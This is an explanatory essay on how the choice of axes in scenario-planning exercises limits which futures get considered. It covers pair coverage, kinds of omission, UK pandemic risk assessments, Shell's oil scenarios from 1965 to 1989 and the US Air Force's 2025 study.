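# How the choice of axes in scenario exercises shaped which futures were considered

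## What an axis is and how it can leave a future out

A scenario exercise is a way of planning for an uncertain future. Oil companies, defence ministries, intelligence agencies, climate scientists and AI researchers have all run them. The organisers describe a few ways the world might look in ten, twenty or fifty years, then ask how a plan would fare in each. Each description is called a scenario, and is meant to test plans, not to predict the future. The scenarios that the organisers publish, and that people then work with, are called the scenario set.

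A sponsor with decisions to make usually commissions the work. In 2021 the British government commissioned scenarios as part of its strategy for net zero greenhouse gas emissions. The Government Office for Science, which advises the Prime Minister and cabinet, wrote four scenarios of British society in 2050 and added a model of the energy system to each. Officials have used them to test policy options. The office's *Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for civil servants, describes the method of testing. Each group takes one scenario, imagines that the world is as described, and marks every option as robust, redundant or in need of modification. An option that works in every scenario can go forward, while one that works only in some becomes a contingency plan or goes back for changes.

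A policy that passes such a test is robust only across the set of scenarios used. Futuribles' *Scenario Building*, a short account of the technique, recommends it for medium- and long-term policy because it makes a policy direction robust "within a range of environments". Whoever chooses the range therefore determines much of what the test can find.

Four scenarios cannot cover every uncertainty, so the organisers choose a few to vary. Each of these is an axis, a line between two opposite outcomes called its poles. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) gives an example with two axes, one for whether the UK leads or follows in innovation and the other for whether nations are open or closed. Crossing them gives four quadrants with a scenario in each, an arrangement known as the two-axis grid.

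Candidates for axes are critical uncertainties, which are factors that participants judge both very important and very uncertain. That judgement already removes some futures. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, advises teams to gauge uncertainty partly by their own disagreement. If most members expect a factor to develop in the same way, it probably counts as certain. This is a sensible way to find disputes, but if everyone in the room shares a mistaken belief about a factor, that factor will count as certain and nobody will propose it as an axis. The usual remedy is to bring in outside experts, as the Government Office for Science recommends.

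### Counting combinations

Suppose that each axis has two possible outcomes and that a scenario combines one outcome from each axis. Two axes give four combinations, three give eight, and n axes give 2ⁿ. Four scenarios therefore cover all the combinations of two axes, half of those of three axes, and an eighth of those of five axes (4 of 32). The Government Office for Science suggests that a workshop start with at least ten critical uncertainties. Ten uncertainties with two outcomes each give 1,024 combinations, and four scenarios cover one in 256 of them.

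So the two-axis grid looks complete only because the organisers set the other uncertainties aside before counting the possible futures. Those uncertainties often return in the stories. UNDP tells authors to add further drivers of change, such as climate migration, to each quadrant. But if a driver has two possible outcomes and each quadrant shows only one, four of the eight possible combinations of that driver and the two axes are left out.

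It is reasonable to leave some combinations out, because nobody can work with 1,024 stories and many of them would differ in ways that affect no decision. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020), a study of water planning, gives the usual size of a narrative set as about three to nine scenarios, compared with roughly 100 to 15,000 for computer-generated sets. The value of a small set depends on how well it samples the possible combinations.

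Pair coverage is a simple measure of that. It is the share of all pairs of poles, taken from two different axes, that appear together in at least one scenario. Take an invented water company that must decide whether to build a reservoir. It has three axes: rainfall (dry or wet), population (growing or shrinking) and desalination (cheap or dear). There are three ways to pick two axes, and each gives four pairs of poles, so there are 12 pairs to cover. The company might write either of these sets:

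| Scenario | Axes varied separately | Rainfall and population tied together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry, growing, cheap | dry, growing, cheap |
| 2 | dry, shrinking, dear | dry, growing, dear |
| 3 | wet, growing, dear | wet, shrinking, cheap |
| 4 | wet, shrinking, cheap | wet, shrinking, dear |
| Pairs shown | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The set with the tied axes has a pair coverage of 83% because it has no dry region that is losing people and no wet region that is gaining them. The other set reaches 100% with only four of the eight combinations, but it includes a dry, growing region only alongside cheap desalination. The company therefore never considers the future in which it would need the reservoir most, where the region is dry and growing and desalination is expensive. The lower-scoring set does include that future. High pair coverage shows that a set is varied, but the planners still have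 to ask which combinations would break the plan.

Software testers use the same measure, because faults often appear only when two settings coincide. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* has an example with four on-off variables and four tests, in which 19 of the 24 possible pairs of settings occur, or 79%. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, also gives a stricter score, which counts two variables as covered only when all four of their possible pairs of settings occur. By that rule, the same tests cover two of the six pairs of variables. The stricter score is harsh on small scenario sets, since three pairs of settings out of four count for nothing.

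With five axes there are 40 pairs of poles from different axes. Four scenarios can show at most 36 of these pairs, but six can show all 40. One way is to put every axis at its first pole in one scenario, then put each axis at its second pole in three of the other five, using a different three for each axis. Six scenarios still leave out 26 of the 32 possible combinations of all five axes. Adding scenarios also brings repetition. In *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (2024), Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues examined six well-known sets and found them fairly diverse, with a trade-off between covering more of the space and adding redundancy.

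A team can calculate pair coverage only for the axes it has, between the poles it has set. Some of the most serious omissions happen earlier, when the team identifies its axes and sets their poles.

### Five kinds of omission

The simplest way to leave a future out is a *missing axis*, where the exercise never varies the relevant uncertainty at all. The water company varies rainfall, population and desalination costs, but assumes that farmers upstream will keep drawing their present share of the river. A set of scenarios can include every pair of values from different axes and still have this fault.

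Sometimes the axis is there, but the real outcome lies beyond one of its poles. This is a *range set too narrow*. It happens, for example, when the company sets its dry pole at the driest year on record and a drier year follows. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that affects whole sets, called conservatism, in which every scenario stays close to what people regard as business as usual.

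A *bundled axis* combines two separate uncertainties so that they can only change together. The water company does this if it defines an axis as "pressure on supply", with dry weather and a growing population at one end and wet weather and a shrinking population at the other. This mistake is easy to make in ordinary workshops because the Government Office for Science allows teams to build one overarching axis from a cluster of related uncertainties. The resulting axis is easy to explain to a minister, but it leaves out futures in which dry weather coincides with a shrinking population, or wet weather with a growing one.

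A *discarded combination* is a future that the organisers' axes could describe but that the organisers ruled out. The company drops every scenario that pairs wet weather with cheap desalination, reasoning that nobody in a wet region would pay to develop the technology. Drier countries then develop it, and the price falls everywhere. Organisers do have to rule out some combinations. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2022) reports that most authors want scenarios to be internally consistent as well as dissimilar. But declaring that two outcomes cannot occur together is a forecast, and it can be wrong. Organisers also drop combinations because they find them dull, which is harder to defend.

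Lastly, a future can be *excluded by the brief*. The company's directors ask how to meet demand from its own sources, so no scenario includes buying water from a neighbour. The Government Office for Science gives the example of a team that asks about the future of the car and is likely to miss changes it would find by asking about the future of mobility. An axis may well be missing in such cases too, but the sponsor removed it, so criticising the scenario writers would miss the cause.

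Britain's planning for epidemics before 2020 in effect bundled two uncertainties, the type of disease and the size of the outbreak. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) examined the national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019. Each had two worst-case scenarios for human infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic, with 750,000 deaths in the first two editions and 820,000 in the third. The other was a new disease other than influenza, with 200 deaths in 2014 and 2019 and at most 1,000 in 2016. The assessors were writing single worst cases and had not set out to cross two axes, but the scenarios they chose left out a pandemic of anything other than influenza.

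A third uncertainty, the effect of countermeasures, was tied to those two. The 2019 influenza scenario left out the effect of any countermeasures, while the scenario for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. The assessments therefore included no pandemic in which contact tracing would be the first line of defence.

### Judging a past exercise

Counting how many scenarios came true is a poor way to judge an old scenario set, because at least three of the four scenarios in a two-axis grid must fail to happen. The Government Office for Science tells users to expect that no single scenario will come true, but that parts of several will. A fairer test is whether the set included a future close enough to the real one to have exposed the weak points in the plans of the day.

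Hindsight makes omissions harder to judge, because an omitted event looks obvious once it has happened. Several witnesses told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the pandemic had been a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable contemplation. The Inquiry disagreed, holding that earlier outbreaks of SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable.

The Inquiry had the benefit of hindsight, and the evidence from before 2020 is more mixed. Experts throughout the Western world ranked influenza as the greatest large-scale health emergency, and the 2014 and 2016 scenarios followed the advice of an expert committee. But in 2013 that committee had cautioned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond an outbreak like SARS. Dame Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the response to swine flu had also recorded unease that people might read a worst-case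 scenario as a prediction. Warnings written before the event deserve the most weight, since they show what a careful planner could have known. By that standard the Inquiry's verdict holds up, because the experts had said they could not estimate the size of a non-influenza epidemic, which is a good reason to vary the size in the scenarios.

The judgement should also take account of limited resources. Katharine Hammond directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which produced the assessments, and said that multiple pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff and effort than it had. That is a reasonable argument against producing dozens of scenarios, but a weaker one against adding a single scenario.

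Some futures are included in the scenarios but get no attention. Between 2008 and 2019, the risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan, received only interim plans belonging to individual health agencies, and was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed. Better axes would not have helped, because a SARS-like outbreak was already one of the two scenarios. There are also futures that no exercise could reasonably have listed. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, told the Inquiry that "fore-knowledge is never complete".

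### Evidence that the axes narrowed a decision

An omission may be real and still have changed nothing. Evidence that it did affect a decision comes in three grades.

The weakest evidence that a future was left out is testimony from the people who used the planning documents. Matt Hancock, health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the public risk register assumed large numbers of people would fall ill and mentioned no action to prevent it. His predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed that this was a failure of doctrine, and England's chief medical officer, Sir Christopher Whitty, "half" agreed. All three knew the system from the inside, but they spoke years later, with their reputations at stake, when it was convenient to blame a document. The Government Office for Science concedes that the impact of futures work is hard to prove after the event, even for those who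 want to claim credit.

Records showing that officials tested their options only against the scenario set are stronger evidence. In a workshop for the Environment Agency and the environment department, the Government Office for Science used four ready-made scenarios about wireless technology to test ways of making environmental monitoring more resilient. If a file contains a workshop like this and no other test, then nobody checked the chosen option against whatever the four scenarios left out, although it might have passed that test too.

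The best evidence that axes matter is a decision that changed when the axes changed. Governments seldom take the same decision twice with different scenario sets, so the clearest comparisons come from computer models. *Assessing the Efficacy of Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning* (Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, 2010) compared a fixed master plan for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport with an adaptive plan. Across a large range of futures, the adaptive plan had a smaller spread of outcomes and exposed the airport less to bad ones. McPhail and colleagues describe a 2012 airport planning experiment in which a static plan beat an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but lost when they covered a wide range, so too narrow a range would have led the airport to the wrong plan.

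The reversal does not always happen. McPhail and colleagues ran their own trial on a standard textbook problem, in which a town releases pollution into a lake and must set a limit for each of the next hundred years. Five inputs are uncertain, including the rate at which the lake clears itself. The researchers scored the robustness of each policy under different scenario sets, then measured how closely the resulting rankings agreed. The choice of set changed the scores a lot but the rankings relatively little, so the town would have reached much the same decision with any of them. However, all the sets sampled the same five inputs, so the trial does not show what would have happened if one of those axes had been missing.

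## Shell's first scenarios, 1965 to 1989

The most famous claim that scenarios changed a company's decisions concerns Royal Dutch Shell and the 1973 oil crisis. The story helped spread the method far beyond the oil industry. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) cites a US government report which estimated that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed derived from Shell's process. Wilkinson, a former Shell scenario planner, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario work.

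Shell started from a single forecast. In 1965 it introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computer-driven system that produced six-year forecasts on the assumption that the business would keep growing in a familiar world. Oil projects last much longer than that. In the same year Jimmy Davidson, who ran economics and planning for the exploration and production division, asked Ted Newland, a company veteran, to start an activity called Long-Term Studies. Newland later recalled that he got a cubicle on the 18th floor and almost no instructions.

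His first product was a study of the world up to 2000. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), a history based on the scenario archives at Oxford, traces it to a 1967 exercise at the Hudson Institute, the American futurist Herman Kahn's research firm. It described two worlds. In the "Belle Epoque", trade was free, raw materials stayed plentiful and multinational companies came to dominate world production. In the "World of Internal Contradictions", governments in both producing and consuming countries took control of energy, and the big oil companies declined and disappeared.

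Newland and a new colleague, Henk Alkema, then began to write alternative futures for the oil price and sent the first of them to senior executives by mid-1971. Around that time Davidson, by then head of planning for the whole group, brought in Pierre Wack from Shell's French subsidiary to get the executives to pay attention. Wack became the method's best-known exponent through two articles in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, after he retired.

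### The French grid and the four scenarios of 1971

Shell tried a two-axis grid in France, but Wack thought the trial a failure. As Wack (1985) recounts in *Scenarios*, Shell's French company faced two large uncertainties in 1970. Natural gas might be plentiful or scarce, and France might keep or relax the rules that favoured its national oil companies. Crossing these uncertainties gave four scenarios. Writing each in the detail of a normal plan would have almost quadrupled the work, and the four pointed to simplistic, conflicting strategies. Wack concluded that combining obvious uncertainties did little to help anyone decide.

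Wilkinson and Kupers agree that two-axis grids were "never core to the Shell practice". They say people associate the grids with Shell because of Peter Schwartz, who ran its scenario team in the early 1980s and later promoted grids at a consultancy, Global Business Network.

Shell's first set for the whole group, in 1971, had four scenarios and no grid. Scenario I was free of surprises and came almost unchanged from the old planning system. In Scenario II, the Teheran Agreement, which fixed the oil-producing governments' tax on each barrel, came up for renegotiation in 1975. The governments tripled the tax, which slowed the world economy. In Scenario III, the economy grew half as fast as in Scenario I, with protective tariffs and weak demand for oil. In Scenario IV, coal and nuclear power took business from oil.

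Wack thought the four scenarios were respectable by the usual standards, since they covered a wide range and each was consistent, but Shell's top managers could not use them. The managers were used to risk and regularly decided whether to spend $5 million or $50 million on drilling for oil that might not be there. For those decisions, they could reason from geological theory and comparable rock formations. In the scenarios, growth might be high or low and taxes might rise a little or a lot, but the managers had no grounds for judging which.

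### Building on what was already determined

Wack responded by separating what was still open from what had, in effect, already happened. He compared the latter to heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows the rain has fallen can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad a few days later and Benares after that. He called the rain a predetermined element, and a planner who treats the flood at Benares as uncertain has overlooked the rain.

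To find such elements in the oil market, the team asked what each producing government would want. At the expected rate of production, Iran's reserves would start to shrink after about five years, so Iran would gain by raising prices and perhaps pumping less. Oil companies' logic implied that Saudi Arabia would produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but this would earn more than its government could usefully spend, and oil in the ground would hold its value better than money in a bank. The team sorted the exporters by the size of their reserves and their capacity to absorb revenue. According to Wack, no country had plenty of both, so none had both the oil to meet the forecast demand and a reason to pump it. This was also a two-by-two grid, but it sorted countries by motive and was a step towards ruling futures out.

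In September 1972 the planners gave top management six scenarios in two families:

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| A1 | Oil supply is disrupted around 1975, and private companies deal with the shortage |
| A2 | Oil supply is disrupted around 1975, and governments intervene |
| A3 | Oil supply is disrupted around 1975, nobody finds a solution, and an energy crisis follows |
| B1 | About ten years of low economic growth keep demand within supply |
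| B2 | Producers and consumers make concessions, and the world muddles through |
| B3 | Three "miracles" allow oil supply to keep growing |

Most Shell managers expected more oil, more refineries and more tankers. Wack used the B family of scenarios to show them what they would have to believe for that growth to continue, not to offer a set of equal possibilities. B3 required very large finds in every oil region at once, though Shell's own staff put the chance of such finds at 30% in any one region. It also required producers to exhaust their reserves to suit their customers. With no spare capacity anywhere, the scenario could hold only if there was no war, accident or unexpected peak in demand.

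The set therefore had one real axis, the response to a disruption that the planners regarded as close to certain, and relying on that judgment was risky. Wack later called the set clumsy for other reasons, because six scenarios were too many and they had no memorable names.

During 1973 the planners dropped the B family. In the main scenarios, a period of turbulence, "the rapids", now led to a world where governments responded either through markets or by direct intervention. The planners wrote two "phantom" scenarios for managers who still hoped for more time, in which the break came 5 or 15 years late. They considered both illusory and used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. They also tried placing the shock before, during and after an economic downturn.

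Wack's account is the fullest, but he wrote it twelve years later. Jefferson (2022) consulted the planning books for *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. He became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, and he dates the term "the rapids" to October 1974, a year after the embargo. The planners had already given the warning in May 1973, in a 38-page paper known as the Pink Book, which set out a single crisis scenario and urged governments to attend to it.

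The books also show how far the planners underestimated the price. In January 1971 a Shell paper put oil at no more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Two years later the highest scenario, "Energy Crisis", reached $6.15. The actual price by 1975 was $13, according to *The man who saw the future*, Art Kleiner's profile of Wack in strategy+business. The profile also says the planners warned of prices as high as $10, which is hard to reconcile with Jefferson's figure of $6.15 from the January book. With either figure, the planners had the right axis but set its upper end too low.

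### What Shell did, and how much the scenarios caused

Arab states imposed an oil embargo in October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War. Shell (2013) wrote in an anniversary booklet that its decision makers were "mentally prepared". Wack, however, estimated that before the embargo no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios, and he compared the scenarios' effect to water on a stone.

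The clearest change was in refining. *Case study* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023) describes the reasoning of Jan Choufoer, who coordinated Shell's refineries. Motorists had no substitute for petrol, but customers who burned heavy fuel oil for heat could switch to coal or gas. If crude oil became expensive, the profit would be in light products such as petrol. Choufoer proposed investing in more cracking, which turns heavy products into light ones, and leaving the heavy-fuel customers to competitors. This "upgrading policy" was expensive but became extremely profitable when prices rose. However, Choufoer already had the idea, and the scenarios gave him support for it.

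Shell also gave its national companies more freedom to decide, because it expected the shock to hit each country differently. Planners told refiners and marketers to expect demand to grow more slowly than the economy, although it had always grown faster before. In Jefferson's experience, the scenario team influenced refining and chemicals mainly by talking managers out of investments based on unfounded optimism. In 1975, for example, he persuaded the chemicals planners that an apparent recovery was only customers rebuilding their stocks.

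Figures for the scenarios' overall effect on Shell's performance are scarce and weak. Mind Tools, a management-training website, repeats the popular claim that Shell rose from seventh to second most profitable oil company in a single year. strategy+business says more cautiously that Shell, which *Forbes* had called the "Ugly Sister" of the industry in the late 1960s, became one of its two leaders alongside Exxon. A change of rank compares Shell with its rivals, but it doesn't show how much of the rise came from the scenarios rather than from Shell's oilfields, refineries or luck.

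Historians disagree about how much the scenarios influenced Shell. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, reports Bretton Fosbrook's view that they may never really have affected the company's operations, and that Wack's reputation owed much to later publicity, some of it by Kleiner. Turnbull, who has read Wack's papers, replies that the forecasts did influence the company. Wilkinson and Kupers, who had more reason than most to defend the method, found "no solid examples" of Shell foreseeing events better than its competitors. BP had also produced a study warning that OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters, might restrict supply, and several companies had warned governments of shortages. Shell may have differed in that some of its managers had already worked out what a shortage would mean for them. The refining policy is good evidence of this, but only for one division.

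The scenarios may also have narrowed what the British government considered. Wack and his colleagues toured the consuming countries in October 1973, and former and seconded oil-company staff brought the method to Whitehall. Turnbull argues that the scenarios limited the responses open to Edward Heath's government, and that Shell promoted energy saving partly to avoid nationalisation. An axis running from market forces to state intervention suited a company that feared intervention. But Turnbull also finds that Wack's influence was indirect and that Heath's government had adopted similar ideas about the future on its own.

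### The warnings Shell ignored and the one it followed

Shell acted on Scenario IV of 1971 and lost money. Davidson later recalled that the work of Newland and his colleagues led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomic, which had a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought out its stake.

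The planners had reasoned that expensive oil would speed the development of coal and nuclear power. Oil did become expensive, but by June 1975 the planners reported in their own book that utilities were deferring or cancelling nuclear plants and that alternative energy was stagnant. Shell needed to test the purchase against a future with expensive oil and disappointing nuclear power, but the planners had excluded that future by tying nuclear growth to the oil price. A "nuclear disappointment" case appeared in the scenarios in January 1976, nearly three years after the start of the year in which Shell made the purchase. It could have been imagined earlier, because in 1971 some people at Shell had pointed to the long construction times of nuclear plants.

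Shell had a warning about Iran but did not use it. Jefferson says that he became convinced in March 1976 that opposition to the Shah would lead to his overthrow, and that only one colleague on the scenario team agreed. A hunch recalled decades later is weak evidence, but the planning book of June 1978 does mention a possible coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran. The revolution came within months, and the oil price rose to $37. Jefferson blames Wack and Newland, whom he calls incorrigible optimists. According to strategy+business, the economies Shell had made since 1973 left it in an even better position this time. These accounts can both be true, because the economies could have helped Shell through a shock that its planners had declined to take seriously.

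The problem grew worse in the 1980s, when top managers largely ignored the scenarios of global growth and shifting power. Wilkinson and Kupers were told that this happened because the team had stopped listening to executives and because its stories were too grand and had too little to do with energy. Kees van der Heijden, who took over in 1988, responded with long interviews with Shell's leaders about their main concerns. The interviews made the scenarios more relevant, but they also gave these leaders more say over which uncertainties went into scenarios that were supposed to challenge their assumptions.

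### Cheap oil and a weaker Soviet Union

After the second price shock, most of the industry expected oil prices to keep rising, but Shell's planners considered a fall. Jefferson, by then working for Shell's European organisation, issued a scenario called "Hard Times" in November 1979, in which the price rose sharply, fell and then partly recovered. The central planners published their own "Hard Times" in March 1981. A year later, Newland recited "Humpty Dumpty" to the managing directors to describe what was about to happen to OPEC. In the "Next Wave" scenario, oil dropped to $18 a barrel by 1986 or 1987 (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005, *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*), and the actual price collapsed at the end of 1985.

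This time the range was wide enough, and managers used it. In 1981 senior managers were pressing the refinery planners to justify expansion, and Jefferson used "Hard Times" to argue them out of it. According to Wack's article, Shell sold its surplus oil that same year, before the glut, while other companies were stockpiling after war broke out between Iran and Iraq. A young planner, Mia de Kuijper, drew the more radical conclusion that if oil became an ordinary commodity, a trader in Rotterdam would have more influence on its price than Shell's directors. Jefferson nevertheless maintains that Wack and Newland prepared for the collapse too late.

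Shell's work on the Soviet Union began in 1982 with a set of scenarios about the centrally planned economies. In one, called "Devolution", Central and Eastern Europe opened up gradually because it needed Western technology and consumer goods. This let managers think about the Soviet bloc as a future market and partner at a time when others, quite naturally, treated it as fixed. Cornelius and colleagues, two of them Shell economists, count the Soviet collapse among the events that the scenarios anticipated. That is generous, because "Devolution" described a gradual opening rather than the break-up of a state.

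### What the sets left out

Wack says that his team first tried to produce scenarios it "would not be ashamed of" when it later compared them with reality. Applying that test means asking which futures a set of scenarios left out. The $6.15 ceiling made the price range too narrow, and the link between expensive oil and nuclear growth bundled two variables into one axis. The planners were right to discard the combinations in the B scenarios, because low growth followed the disruption and did not prevent it.

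Andersson argues that, from 1967 onwards, all the scenario sets contrasted a harmonious world of markets with a world of decline under state control. On her reading, no scenario showed government intervention turning out well. This fits the 1967 pair, whose two worlds returned under the same names in 1974. It fits the oil scenarios less well, because in the "Dirigiste Solution" of January 1973 governments subsidised energy and restrained consumption with public support.

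Climate change was not one of the axes. Andersson found almost nothing in the scenario archives about the effects of burning fossil fuels, and concludes that the planners did not use scenarios to discuss carbon dioxide until the late 1980s. Shell knew about the greenhouse effect much earlier. It helped to fund a scientific workshop on the carbon cycle in 1977, and DeSmog's *Lost Decade* (2023), an investigation based on company documents, reports that the company knew more about the effect in the 1970s and early 1980s than it admitted in public. An internal study followed in 1985, and Shell UK's scenarios of October 1986 had a section on climate. The central team took up sustainability after Shell's chairman, Lo van Wachem, told it to do so in the mid-1980s. This suggests the sponsor's priorities had kept the subject out, although there is no record of anyone forbidding it.

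In 1989, climate policy finally shaped a set of Shell's global scenarios, and the company settled on two scenarios as its norm. It had gone from six or seven in the early years to three by the mid-1970s, but managers given three tended to pick the middle one as a forecast. Two were easier to remember but inevitably left more out. In "Global Mercantilism", trade was protectionist and economic rivalry came before the environment. In "Sustainable World", the global economy held together and the environment came first. Neither scenario combined an open world economy with environmental neglect, or protectionism with environmental care.

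## The two-axis grid becomes the standard method, and US security planners try more axes, 1985 to 2006

While Shell was cutting its set down to two scenarios, Peter Schwartz was teaching other organisations to write four. His book *The Art of the Long View* (1991) set out a procedure that managers could follow without having worked under Pierre Wack, and his consultancy, Global Business Network, ran it for clients. By 2007 the two-axis grid had become the dominant method. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins counted 23 techniques for building scenarios and regretted that most practitioners did not know there was more than one. They credit Wack with creating the grid, although he had tried it in France and rejected it.

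### What each step can lose

The procedure begins with a decision, such as whether the water company from the earlier example should build its reservoir. The managers list the driving forces that could make the reservoir a success or a waste of money, such as rainfall, population, the price of desalination and farming upstream. They rank these forces by importance and uncertainty and make the top two the axes of a grid. Then they write a story for each quadrant and see how the reservoir fares in it. Schwartz also had teams choose signposts, early events that would show which story was coming true.

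The wording of the decision rules out some futures. If the managers ask how large the reservoir should be, nobody will write a story about a company that does without one. The list of forces depends on who takes part.

Ranking is the most harmful step, because a team that starts with ten forces drops eight of them here. Workshops often rank by vote, which favours whatever most people already worry about. Suppose ten managers score each force for importance from 1 to 10. All ten give population a 6. Two engineers who know the river give upstream farming a 10, and the other eight, who have never thought about it, give it a 3. Population ranks higher, with an average of 6 against 4.4 for farming. The average hides the group's disagreement about farming, and by UNDP's test that disagreement is a reason to keep farming under consideration. Letting the two engineers explain their scores before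 a second vote would take perhaps ten minutes.

In a vote, the managers also judge each force separately, but a grid needs two that work well together. If rainfall and river flow get the most votes, two of the four quadrants will look absurd, because rainfall and river flow mostly rise and fall together. The managers will probably drop those quadrants or merge the axes. They never voted on whether the combination of dry weather and expensive desalination would be the hardest test of the reservoir.

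In the last step, the team writes one story for each quadrant, though each quadrant contains many possible worlds. Readers then tend to treat that story as if it described the whole quadrant, so if the story is dull or pleasant, the whole quadrant looks safe to ignore.

### Axes before the stories, or after

Planners who draw the same four boxes may use them quite differently. In *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method*, Rafael Ramirez and Angela Wilkinson, who also co-wrote the history of Shell's scenarios, found that interpretations of the grid vary a good deal even within one school of scenario planning. They compare two of these interpretations, and they think the method is harder than it looks.

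Which futures a team omits depends most on whether it chooses the axes before or after it develops the stories. When the axes come first, the team deduces its four worlds from them. This is quick, and anyone can see where the worlds came from. It can also lead people to consider a combination they would otherwise never have considered, such as a dry region that is losing population. But all four worlds then depend on the two axes, and a team may write a thin story for an awkward quadrant simply because the diagram has a space for it.

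A team can also collect its stories first, from interviews or research, then look for two axes that sort them. The stories can then contain events that nobody would have deduced from a pair of uncertainties. But the team will choose axes that suit the stories it already has. If two stories land in the same quadrant, the team may have to drop one, even if the difference between them is what matters for the decision. The finished diagram also makes it look as if the team worked through the combinations systematically, when it may have drawn the diagram last.

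### The Air Force tries three axes

In December 1994 the chief of staff of the US Air Force asked Air University, the service's college in Alabama, what capabilities the United States would need to have the dominant future air and space forces. The study looked 30 years ahead. In *Alternate Futures for 2025*, Engelbrecht, Bivins and colleagues (1996) describe how they built the worlds in which other teams would test their ideas for aircraft, satellites and weapons. Engelbrecht and colleagues' main measure of success was avoiding surprise.

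The study's 225 participants, in 14 seminars, came up with more than 100 driving forces. One or two people from each seminar then formed a smaller group, which cut the list to five: America's view of the world, the environment and resources, economics, technology, and the nature of global power. After three months of research and argument, the group had reduced these to three by folding economics into global power and dropping the environment as less relevant to air and space forces. It stopped at three partly because three axes are easy to draw.

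Abby Gray, who taught at the Air Command and Staff College, questioned whether another group would have found the same forces. The team conceded that its process did not guarantee a unique set, but replied that it did produce forces the decision maker accepted as important. This is an odd defence, because the exercise was meant to protect the decision maker from surprise.

The first axis, "American World View", ran from Domestic to Global and covered both the willingness and the capability of the United States to lead. The team called the technology axis "ΔTeK". At its Constrained pole, technology advanced slowly and few could exploit it, while at its Exponential pole, breakthroughs came in many fields and many could exploit them. On the "World Power Grid", power was either Concentrated in a few actors able to dominate others or Dispersed among thousands. The three axes gave eight corners,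 and the team named them all:

| World | American outlook | Technology | World power | Developed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Cacophony | Global | Exponential | Dispersed | Yes |
| Star Trek | Global | Exponential | Concentrated | No |
| Gulliver's Travails | Global | Constrained | Dispersed | Yes |
| Pax Americana | Global | Constrained | Concentrated | No |
| Byte! | Domestic | Exponential | Dispersed | No |
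| Zaibatsu | Domestic | Exponential | Concentrated | Yes |
| Hooverville | Domestic | Constrained | Dispersed | No |
| King Khan | Domestic | Constrained | Concentrated | Yes |

The team kept the four worlds it thought would be hardest for the military. In Gulliver's Travails, America wears itself out policing a world of new states and terrorists. In Zaibatsu, multinational corporations run the world and keep it fairly peaceful, so the armed forces struggle to stay relevant. In Digital Cacophony, almost anyone can get weapons of mass destruction, and in King Khan, an Asian superpower overtakes a United States in depression. The discarded worlds seemed easier. Star Trek has a single world culture and enough technology to solve many of its problems, which makes it "a nice future to live in". In Pax Americana, America can keep order, and in Byte!, small high-tech communities mostly leave each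 other alone. King Khan already included all the troubles of Hooverville, the other discarded world.

The team chose the four worlds partly because each pole appears in two of them. But across the four, power is always dispersed when America is engaged with the world and concentrated when it turns inward, so pair coverage is 10 out of 12, or 83%. By discarding the other four corners, the team had turned its three axes back into a two-axis grid, with technology on one axis and the other two uncertainties combined on the second. Replacing Digital Cacophony and Zaibatsu with Star Trek and Byte! would have covered all 12 pairs.

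The sponsors then asked for two more worlds. Senior commanders wanted one built from the themes common to the first four, so the team set all three axes to their midpoints and called the result Halfs and Half-Naughts. Futurists had warned that readers would take a world in the middle for the most likely one. The chief of staff wanted a stopping point in 2015, with a major war fought using only weapons already in service or in the budget. The team reasoned that this condition required technology to be Constrained, so the chief of staff's request fixed one axis of the resulting world, 2015 Crossroads, before the team began writing it.

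### The six worlds and the real 2025

| World | Close to what happened | Far from what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gulliver's Travails | A terrorist attack on American soil in 2002 draws US forces into operations around the world | China breaks up, and the United Nations has 297 members (it had 193 in 2025) |
| Zaibatsu | The US military depends on private companies in space | Corporations discourage wars, and fusion supplies much of the world's electricity |
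| Digital Cacophony | People spend much of their lives online and distrust what they find there | The United Nations dissolves by 2010, and citizens vote electronically on every issue |
| King Khan | China becomes a superpower | It merges with Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, and America can no longer compete |
| Halfs and Half-Naughts | China seizes the Spratly Islands in 2017, and Washington does little more than protest | The European Union and Russia are roughly as powerful as the United States and China |
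| 2015 Crossroads | A crisis between Russia and Ukraine threatens to become a war | The United States, Russia and China manage world security together |

Some of these are impressive, given that Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and that China had built military bases on reefs in the Spratlys by 2017. Gulliver's Travails also describes the strain of the decade after September 2001 rather well. But none of the six worlds has the central feature of 2025, a rivalry between the United States and China in which both are strong and technologically advanced and the United States is still active abroad.

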